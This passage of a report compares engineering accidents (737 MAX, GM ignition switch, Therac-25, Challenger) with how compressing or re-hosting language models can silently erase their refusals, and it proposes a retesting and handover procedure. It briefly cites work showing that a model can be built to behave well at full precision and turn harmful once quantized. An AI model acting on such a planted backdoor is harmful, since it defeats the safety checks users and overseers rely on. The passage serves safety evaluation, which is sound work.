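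Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the second-lowest of four failure classes (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). The worse classes require more analysis. Boeing's engineers considered the 2.5-degree limit, but in the simulator they tested only the 0.6-degree movement at high speed. They never simulated several activations in a row, or a faulty sensor with all the other warnings it sets off. After the limit changed, Boeing reviewed the hazard classification but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so KNKT thinks the regulator's flight-control specialists may not have known about the new limit.

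The choice of failure class determined whether one sensor was enough. A major failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous one must be a hundred times rarer, which generally requires measurements from two sensors. KNKT estimated that by the first crash the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, with two sensors on each aircraft, and had one sensor failure, or one per million sensor hours. A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, but this estimate is a tenth of the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

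### Who learned that MCAS had grown

Much of what the public knows about the 737 MAX's development comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure based on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the expanded version of MCAS on 30 March 2016. Teal later said he did not know when he approved it that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

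He also did not know that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers recorded this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who prepared, approved or received these documents were authorised to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

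Other engineers asked the right questions about sensor failure but got poor answers. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after the change, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Participants in a review meeting a week later decided that other systems would react to such a failure and that MCAS needed no redesign. Boeing also relied on the pilots, assuming they would respond within four seconds.

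About three hours after the approval on 30 March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version better than the new one. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had changed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew. Leverkuhn and Teal both believed somebody should have told him, but neither was certain anybody had.

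The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that several certification engineers first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that it had told the FAA, even though the information had not reached the officials who most needed it.

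Boeing made this more likely by dividing the MCAS documents between two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autopilot system. When the committee's staff asked whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, Teal answered that "the certification plans would have to be updated". A panel of international regulators found that nobody had updated the plans to describe MCAS's expansion.

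The name MCAS was also unhelpful. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that its employees repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The company had also used the name for a function on a military tanker, which had three protections that the MAX version lacked: it used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

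Information was also lost after the aircraft entered service. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew was flying the same aircraft when MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations over 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they switched off the stabiliser's motor and flew on by hand. The captain then logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but left out the continuous stall warning and the switches he had used. The mechanics worked on the wrong fault, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

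One more alert, warning that the left and right sensors disagreed, could have led the mechanics to the sensor that was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The certified design included this alert, but a supplier's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing tested the software in 2015 without noticing the error, discovered it in August 2017, and scheduled the repair for 2020.

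### Who answered for the crashes

KNKT's investigators do not assign blame, but US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decides on pilot training. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, which the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) breaks down into a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for the aircraft's buyers and $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

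In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). A year later the department reached a new deal that let the company avoid prosecution, despite objections from many of the families and two Democratic senators, whom OPB (2025) quotes.

The charge concerned what two employees had told one FAA office. Nobody faced a criminal charge over the missing simulator test or the outdated assessment. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that Boeing pointed out that other employees had told other FAA officials about the expansion. Teal maintained that the aircraft was safe when certified because Boeing had followed the process. A draft FAA review found gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances".

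The committee's Democratic staff concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had failed. Its leading Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions it now needed to re-evaluate, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*. The two sides disagreed about blame, but on either account the process let planes carry people with a much more powerful function whose new limit had not been tested in a simulator. Thompson's argument about defective structures applies well here, and the people who could have changed the process had more to answer for than the criminal case suggests.

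### The General Motors ignition switch

Boeing's records described the new MCAS, but at General Motors (GM) the company's own investigators could not tell that a part had changed. GM had fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags.

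In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved a version with a new spring and plunger but kept the old part number. The new parts made the key much harder to turn by accident. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) gives a torque of 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for a new replacement. The change improved the switch but still did harm, because making it under the old part number hid evidence of the defect in switches already on the road.

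A GM investigator noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. When GM staff asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he said it had not. He later testified that he did not remember authorising the change, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* reports that the change became widely known only after a plaintiff's expert X-rayed early and late switches. A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows that the supplier confirmed the change in October 2013, seven and a half years after the approval. Even then, GM could not say exactly when the new switch had gone into production. The trade magazine Auto Service World notes that the shared part number made the bad switches hard or impossible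 to identify, so GM had to recall far more cars.

Few people connected the switch with the airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's internal inquiry, describes a review committee in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). The committee included engineers from different vehicle systems so that somebody would notice if a problem in one part affected another. Even so, GM staff treated the stalling as an inconvenience for years because drivers could still steer.

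GM dismissed 15 employees, including DeGiorgio, and in 2015 agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one senator said, "Management was the problem here, not the workers." DeGiorgio's denial misled his colleagues whether he lied or forgot. A new part number would have shown them that the part had changed, without their having to ask him, and GM's managers were responsible for a system that let him keep the old one. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called keeping the number "not an acceptable process," according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*.

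### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which became a standard study in software safety.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical locks kept the beam from firing without the target, whatever the software did. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the earlier software and relied mostly on software for this protection, without duplicating all of the Therac-20's protective hardware.

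In two of the accidents, both in Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds. The software missed the correction while it was setting the machine's magnets, and the patient received the strong beam with no target in the way. A physicist in Chicago later found the same error in the software of the older Therac-20. On that machine, unusual editing by students had only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers. The software had never been safe by itself, but it looked safe after years of use on the Therac-20 because the hardware kept its errors from causing harm.

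AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still claimed that its repair had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. The company eventually added independent hardware protection under pressure from regulators and users.

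The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided who was at fault. One programmer had written the software, and AECL's staff could not tell the lawyers what training or experience he had. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming him or any single bug, because another bug could still have killed a patient after that one was fixed. In 1987, a different software error caused a patient in Washington state to receive an overdose.

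### Challenger

Before the space shuttle Challenger accident, the limit on acceptable damage to the booster rockets' seals changed more than the seals themselves. Seven astronauts died on 28 January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the boosters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the rubber seals in these joints to survive each flight undamaged, but one was damaged on the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981.

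The sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records to trace the next four years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint still had a safety margin and wrote down their reasons. Managers accepted the reasons, and similar damage then counted as expected. When worse damage appeared, the same people repeated the process, and each safe return became a reason to accept a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

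The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. The air at launch was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch, and no test had shown that the seals would work in such cold. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for how specialised units, layers of management and reporting rules kept such knowledge from spreading. The Marshall managers thought they had settled the matter at their own level, and the rules did not clearly require them to report a settled concern.

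Some critics find Vaughan's account too forgiving. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster thought Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them to their superiors. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan blamed culture for what he saw as a use of power, since managers under pressure to launch had overruled engineers who recognised the danger. The records support Perrow at least for the last months before the disaster. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill people, so the damage had not come to seem normal to everyone. Vaughan's account is stronger for the earlier flights, when the engineers themselves kept finding reasons to accept the damage. Nobody faced prosecution, but Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee.

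### Questions to ask at a model handover

Four faults recur in these cases, though not every case has all four. Each fault suggests a question for a team to ask before it accepts a changed model.

| Recurring fault | Question for the handover |
|---|---|
| Safety evidence outlives the thing it describes | Which exact version and settings produced this refusal rate, and what has changed since? |
| A change gets no new identity | Can we tell this copy from the last one without asking the person who made it? |
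| Each group assumes that another has the protection | Which other safeguard are we counting on, and has its owner tested it with this version? |
| Nobody owns the interface | Who must find out what this change does to everything that depends on the model, and can that person stop the handover? |

A team can answer the first question correctly and still make the mistake that Vaughan described. Suppose a company allows each new version's refusal rate for harmful requests to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten versions, the rate could have fallen from 95 to 85 per cent, although every version passed. Comparing each version with the first approved version as well would reveal the decline.

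Model developers can answer the second question more easily than GM could. Software can compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one number in a file changes. But the hash of a weights file does not cover the system prompt, the temperature or the filter, so the label needs to identify the whole configuration. The label should also reach the people who rely on it. Boeing gave successive versions of its MCAS document revision letters, but this did not help FAA engineers who never saw them.

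The blown fuses on the Therac-20 help answer the third question. They showed that a safeguard was working, but they looked like a nuisance. The blocked answers in a filter's log similarly show what the model would have told users without the filter. If only the deployment team reads that log, the compression team may believe that its compressed copy refuses well when the filter is blocking many answers that the copy should have refused. Another company might then use the same copy without the filter.

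Naming a person does not fully answer the fourth question. Teal was responsible for the MAX's design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported to him directly. He told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that all of the engineers worked for him in one sense and none did in another. He had the authority to approve MCAS but lacked the facts he needed to judge it. Whoever approves a compressed model should at least see its refusal results and any objections from the engineers first.

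### Where the comparison is weak

All four cases are famous because people died, so they cannot show how often such arrangements fail. *Auto Service World* notes that manufacturers commonly alter parts during production, and most such changes never make the news. If successful projects leave changes unrecorded as often as failed ones do, finding an unrecorded change after an accident shows little about what caused the accident. GM's inquiry does not provide that comparison, because it did not look at other parts that were changed but kept their part numbers.

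Comparisons within a case are somewhat better evidence. The same software error injured patients on the Therac-25 but blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had independent hardware protection. This is good evidence for independent protection, even though the machines differed in other ways. The tanker's version of MCAS is much weaker evidence for using two sensors, because far fewer tankers have flown.

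Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The committee's staff already knew which sensor had failed when they searched Boeing's emails, and the engineers who raised these warnings probably raised many others that came to nothing. A company can't stop work for every question and still release a product, but it is reasonable to expect someone to check the answer to a question about safety. A simulator run with a faulty sensor would have shown that MCAS did not shut down.

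A change in a model's safety is also harder to measure than the changes in these accidents. Engineers could state the MCAS limit in degrees and the switch's resistance in newton-centimetres, so they could say exactly how much each had changed. A model has no comparable specification for refusing dangerous requests, and its refusal rate depends on which requests the testers choose. Rounding slightly alters billions of weights, so a compression team can record everything it did to them and still not know which answers have changed until someone tests the model. That test costs far less than a flight test. A team can put the same thousand harmful requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers one by one, without endangering anyone.

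## Testing a model again after each change

A compression team can usually show that a smaller copy of a model still writes and reasons well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that such results do not justify skipping the refusal test, because several compressed copies kept their quality but answered many harmful requests that the original had refused.

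### Good quality, lost refusals

Kadadekar compared 45 compressed versions of six open-weight models with six reference versions. Most of the compressed versions used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at between about 2 and 8 bits per weight. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that measure how a model processes sample text before rounding its weights to 4 bits.

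Each version answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores included BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. The safety prompts covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training), truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar counted a version as a "hidden danger" if its quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the reference version's, while its refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions.

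Compressing Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with AWQ raised its BERTScore by 8.27 points and lowered its refusal rate by 61.82 points. A manager who sees only the BERTScore could easily approve the compressed copy, because it needs far less memory and appears to write better.

Kadadekar reports only changes in refusal rates, so suppose that the original model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the original would answer 50 and the compressed copy about 668. If a filter caught 90 per cent of the harmful answers in both cases, the number reaching users would rise from 5 to about 67, even though the filter team had changed nothing. A manager who saw both numbers would reject the copy. The same model in the GGUF format Q5_K_M, at a little over 5 bits, would be a much better candidate, because in that format the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.73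 points for any of the six models.

The rise in quality should also have made somebody suspicious. Rounding discards information, so a large gain on a similarity score is more likely to come from a change in the model's style than from greater capability.

Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no quality score worked as a general substitute for a safety test.

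Measurements inside the models were little better. Earlier researchers had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity. That direction barely moved in any of the AWQ and GPTQ versions, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the versions that stayed safe. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues point out in *Silent Alarm* (2026) that a model can still recognise a request as dangerous and answer it anyway. Signs that a model recognises dangerous requests are therefore weak evidence that it will refuse them.

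One behavioural sign did work, because versions that refused less also stopped opening their refusals with the same stock phrases. Kadadekar combined four such signs into an index that flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But the index was tuned on those same 45 versions. It also requires a team to send the model harmful requests and collect the answers, and the team might as well count the refusals in those answers directly.

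The study has clear limits. Its largest models have about 7 billion weights, it used only short English exchanges, and Kadadekar worked alone. AI models judged the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent. The disagreements moved none of the ten flagged versions into another category, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. For one version of Mistral 7B, a keyword search and the AI judge disagreed about the refusal rate by 65 points. According to the first judge, no version in the 3-bit format Q3_K_S changed by more than 8.18 points, so one of the nine hidden dangers would miss the ten-point threshold. The worst AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points by either method.

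Researchers already had some evidence that rounding could undo safety work. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported that 4-bit quantization could bring back knowledge that developers had supposedly made a model unlearn. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. In the earlier example, with a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.17 rounded to 0.15. If unlearning had first moved that weight to 0.16, it would still have rounded to 0.15. The same year, Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once someone quantizes it. Others have since proposed ways to preserve refusals during compression or repair them afterwards. Kadadekar lists several but did not test them.

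### Milder results

Light quantization did little damage in the same study. The number in the name of each GGUF format gives its approximate bits per weight.

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusal, by AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
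| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level at which a team can start by assuming that little has changed, but still recommends a check. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights at roughly 4 bits, but their results differ greatly. A handover note that lists only "4-bit" therefore omits the most important detail, which is which of these was used.

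A different 4-bit method, NF4, did much less harm to Llama 3.2 1B. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 harmful prompts before and after compression with NF4. The compressed Llama 3.2 1B answered 5 prompts that the original had refused. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2 such prompts, and Phi-3.5-mini, the worst of the six, answered 10. These numbers may be too low, because the researchers counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if it gave full instructions and used the word only in a warning at the end.

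In this experiment, the number of outcomes that changed in either direction is more useful. For the small Llama, 21 out of 100 changed. If 5 of those changed from refusals to answers, the other 16 changed from answers to refusals, so the refusal rate rose by 11 points. A team that compared only the total refusal rates would have concluded that compression had made the model safer, and missed the 5 requests the model had started to answer.

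Pruning can be worse than quantization, depending on how much of the model is removed. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tested a 13-billion-weight model that reads images and text. They separated coherent refusals from gibberish, because a badly damaged model may fail to help simply by producing nonsense.

| Version | Coherent refusals (%) | Incoherent output (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
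|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% pruned | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

The 4-bit copy kept more refusals than the copies with 30 or 50 per cent of their weights removed. It kept fewer than the lightly pruned copies, but saved far more memory than light pruning could. The half-pruned model produced nonsense instead of a harmful answer so often that it is the safest model by the last column alone. The original model refused only 39 per cent of these requests, so we can learn little from this experiment about models with stronger safety training.

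Compression can also change behaviours other than refusal. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, asked pruned models questions whose correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information. They removed half the weights of Mistral 7B with a method that tries to spare the important ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3.5 per cent, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 per cent. The same treatment raised Gemma 2 9B's perplexity by 46.5 per cent but hardly changed its stereotyped answers. This kind of pruning saved no storage or time on the Apple hardware they used, so a team might accept the extra bias without making the model smaller or faster.

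The choice of model can affect safety more than compression does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), refusal rates for unethical medical requests ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 per cent across five models at 16 bits, a wider gap than any change caused by rounding. Choosing a model with good safety training therefore matters more than choosing its precision, but a model that refuses more of these requests can also lose more refusals when it is compressed.

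### Larger models and compressed memory

There is little evidence about weight rounding in larger models. Kadadekar tested models with up to about 7 billion weights, Li tested models with up to about 8 billion, and Elluru tested one with 13 billion, but the strongest models are far larger. The best evidence on bigger models comes from a different kind of compression, which doesn't change the weights.

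When a model writes an answer, the serving software stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the conversation, so hosting firms often save memory by rounding the numbers in it. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this practice on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured the share of originally refused requests that the models answered after the rounding.

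Mistral 7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. The larger Mistral Small (24 billion weights) had no such problem at 4 bits. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen drastically at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality check would have stopped that version. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8 per cent of its refusals at 2 bits. Even Qwen's 72-billion-weight model collapsed at 2 bits. A larger model may therefore tolerate more rounding, but a team cannot determine a model's limit from its size.

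Moderate settings can do damage too. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, one 8-bit format for the cache turned 30.3 per cent of the smaller Qwen's refusals into answers, and another turned 7.1 per cent. A host can change the cache format without altering the checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to rounding with shared scales, which removes most of the detail from small numbers. In models whose refusals depend on those small numbers, giving each group of numbers its own scale restores most of the refusals. Finer scales don't help models whose refusals depend on the large numbers, so the most sensitive layers in those models have to stay at 16 bits.

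An engineer can find out which repair a model needs by compressing one layer's cache at a time and counting how many refusals disappear. In the smaller Qwen, rounding the first layer's cache to 3 bits alone removed 68.8 per cent of refusals. The engineer then compares coarse and fine scales on the layer that lost the most refusals. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and has recovered up to 97 per cent of the lost refusals.

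### When the host changes the settings

A hosting firm can damage a model's behaviour without compressing it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes their weights, and many firms run them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company complained that Kimi K2's performance differed between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what one such difference looked like from the inside. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and tested its tool calls, the structured requests with which a model asks other software to do something. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid calls on this test. The vLLM setup produced 218.

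Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that signals the start of the model's answer. Moonshot's template for formatting conversations added the marker only if the serving software passed it a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM, the serving software, passed only options that a template explicitly declared, and this template did not declare that one. Both choices were reasonable, but together they left the marker out. After Moonshot changed the template and fixed a related formatting error, the number of valid calls rose about 4.4-fold.

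Even after the repair, the model on vLLM sometimes called tools that the user had not made available. On Moonshot's service, a component called the Enforcer blocks any such call. The Enforcer is not part of the weights, so a firm that downloaded the model did not get it. Similarly, the Therac-25 did not keep the Therac-20's hardware locks.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot later released alongside the model Kimi K2.6. Users had reported strange benchmark scores for an earlier Kimi model. Many of these scores came from the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a related setting on its own service. It then compared its service with those of other firms and found widespread differences that settings alone did not explain. Customers could not tell whether a poor result came from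 a weakness in the model or a mistake by the company hosting it.

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A service that ignores required settings such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Broken image handling, in a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and rounding damage that appear only in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
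| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks |

All six together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or roughly 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test them before customers use them, and it plans to publish a table of the hosts' results.

None of the six checks covers refusals. A host could pass them all with a cache format that makes the model answer harmful requests. Adding a refusal test would take little compute by comparison. In Kadadekar's study, generating and judging the safety answers took about 50 GPU-hours for all 51 versions, or about one each, though a model of Kimi's size would need more. The larger obstacle may be that a developer has to publish reference results and share its harmful prompts, and anyone who has the prompts can train a model to pass the test.

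A shared test is a good arrangement because it combines Moonshot's knowledge of how the model should behave with the host's knowledge of how it is running.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Regulators have begun to specify when a provider must reassess a changed model. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

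A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Examples include a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or which tools it can use. The measure mentions further post-training but not compression. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market.

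A large drop in refusals would surely count as a change in how a model tends to behave. But the duty applies only if the company has grounds to believe that something has changed, and a company that never repeats its refusal test may not have any. Elsewhere in the Code, Measure 1.2 partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life. Each company defines its own trigger points, so it could include compression, but the measure doesn't require it to.

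Appendix 2 creates an easier route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Such a model needs no independent external evaluation and is exempt from the six-monthly reports otherwise required for a company's most capable models. To qualify, it must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
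2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

A compressed model passes the capability test easily, because rounding rarely makes a model more capable. The test makes sense for a new, smaller model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. It doesn't detect the added risk from a compressed copy that understands almost as much as the original and refuses less. The first condition is unlikely to catch this problem either, because the misuse scenario is the same and only its likelihood has changed.

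The remaining condition, the third, refers to "known differences", and a company will know that refusals have fallen only if someone has tested for it. However, after the results of Kadadekar and of Xu and colleagues, a provider can reasonably foresee that compressing a model might reduce its refusals, and the Commission asks companies to leave a wide safety margin for what they do not know. A provider that claimed the exemption for a 4-bit copy without testing its refusals would therefore have a weak case. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that the third condition requires a refusal test on the compressed copy itself.

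The Code also does little about compression by outsiders. A hosting firm that rounds another developer's weights uses almost no training compute, so it normally stays far below the one-third threshold at which it would become a provider.

### A handover procedure

Companies can test a changed model properly before any rule requires it. Li and colleagues propose a simple loop in which a team optimises the model, measures both efficiency and security, and then accepts the result, adjusts it or goes back to the previous version. The invented case of the medical question shows what each part of such a handover would need.

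The compression team would first give its copy a new identifier, which General Motors failed to do when it changed its ignition switch. The identifier should cover the rounding method, cache format and conversation template, as well as the weights, system prompt, temperature and filter. Changing the cache from 16 bits to 8 would then create a new version even if the weights file stayed the same.

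The teams would also write down what they are assuming. The training team would state which version it tested, under which settings, and which protections exist only in its own service, such as Moonshot's Enforcer. The compression team would state what it changed and what it did not test. The deployment team would state which refusals it expects from the model and which it leaves to the filter. Somebody reading all three statements might have noticed that each team was relying on a refusal test nobody had run on the 4-bit copy.

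Testers next run a safety test directly on the version that will ship, using the same software and chips that will serve users. They compare the old and new versions request by request, first with the filter off, to see what the model does, and then with it on, to see what users get. They should include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. At the most extreme cache setting, one of Xu and colleagues' models refused 85 per cent of such requests, up from 2 per cent, while also answering more than half of the dangerous ones it used to refuse. Testers should test long conversations separately, because in the same study the smaller Qwen lost 75 per cent of its refusals when a user built up trust or introduced a role-play first.

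Some answers will differ between runs by chance if the temperature is above zero. Testers can run the old version twice to count these differences, then judge whether the new version differs from the old one by more than that.

Before anybody sees the results, the company should set the limit that blocks a release. Suppose it allows the refusal rate to fall by at most one percentage point. The original refuses 950 out of 1,000 harmful requests and the 4-bit copy refuses 945, so the copy passes. But comparing individual answers might show that the copy answers 30 requests the original refused and refuses 25 that the original answered. A second limit, allowing at most 10 newly answered requests, would stop the release and give the engineers 30 answers to read. If many of them concern medicines, the company has found the fault that would otherwise have hurt its user.

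The engineers could then keep the sensitive layers at higher precision, or choose a format that compresses the model less, and test again. They should include some new requests, since a copy adjusted until it passes one list may still fail on others.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the test includes more requests. If none of *n* requests gets a new answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, which is 3 per cent for 100 requests and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. This applies only to requests like those on the list. Someone must also have the power to enforce a written limit when the launch date is close.

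Companies must also decide when to run the procedure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use by staff and external release, with different protections for each. Models stay in isolated environments during research. They undergo alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and external release adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

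A company can sensibly review a model when it moves from research to staff use and again when it moves from staff use to release, because each move exposes more people to harm and makes mistakes harder to undo. But companies often compress a model after release to serve more users at lower cost, which changes the model without changing its stage. The company should therefore also require a review whenever the version label changes.

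Finally, the deployment team needs to be able to return to the previous version. It keeps that version running or ready to run, with its matching settings and filter, because restoring the old weights under the new template could produce another untested combination. It also practises the switch in advance and decides which signs would trigger it, such as a sudden rise in the number of answers the filter blocks. A company that publishes its weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so before publishing it has to find any requests that the model used to refuse and now answers.

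## Assigning roles inside one organisation

Somebody has to run the refusal tests after each change, and somebody has to have the authority to stop a release when the results are bad. The company in the invented medical case had three competent teams but assigned neither job. Many organisations divide this work using a RACI chart, a table that lists tasks down the side and people along the top, with a letter in each cell marking each person's role in the task.

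### How a RACI chart works

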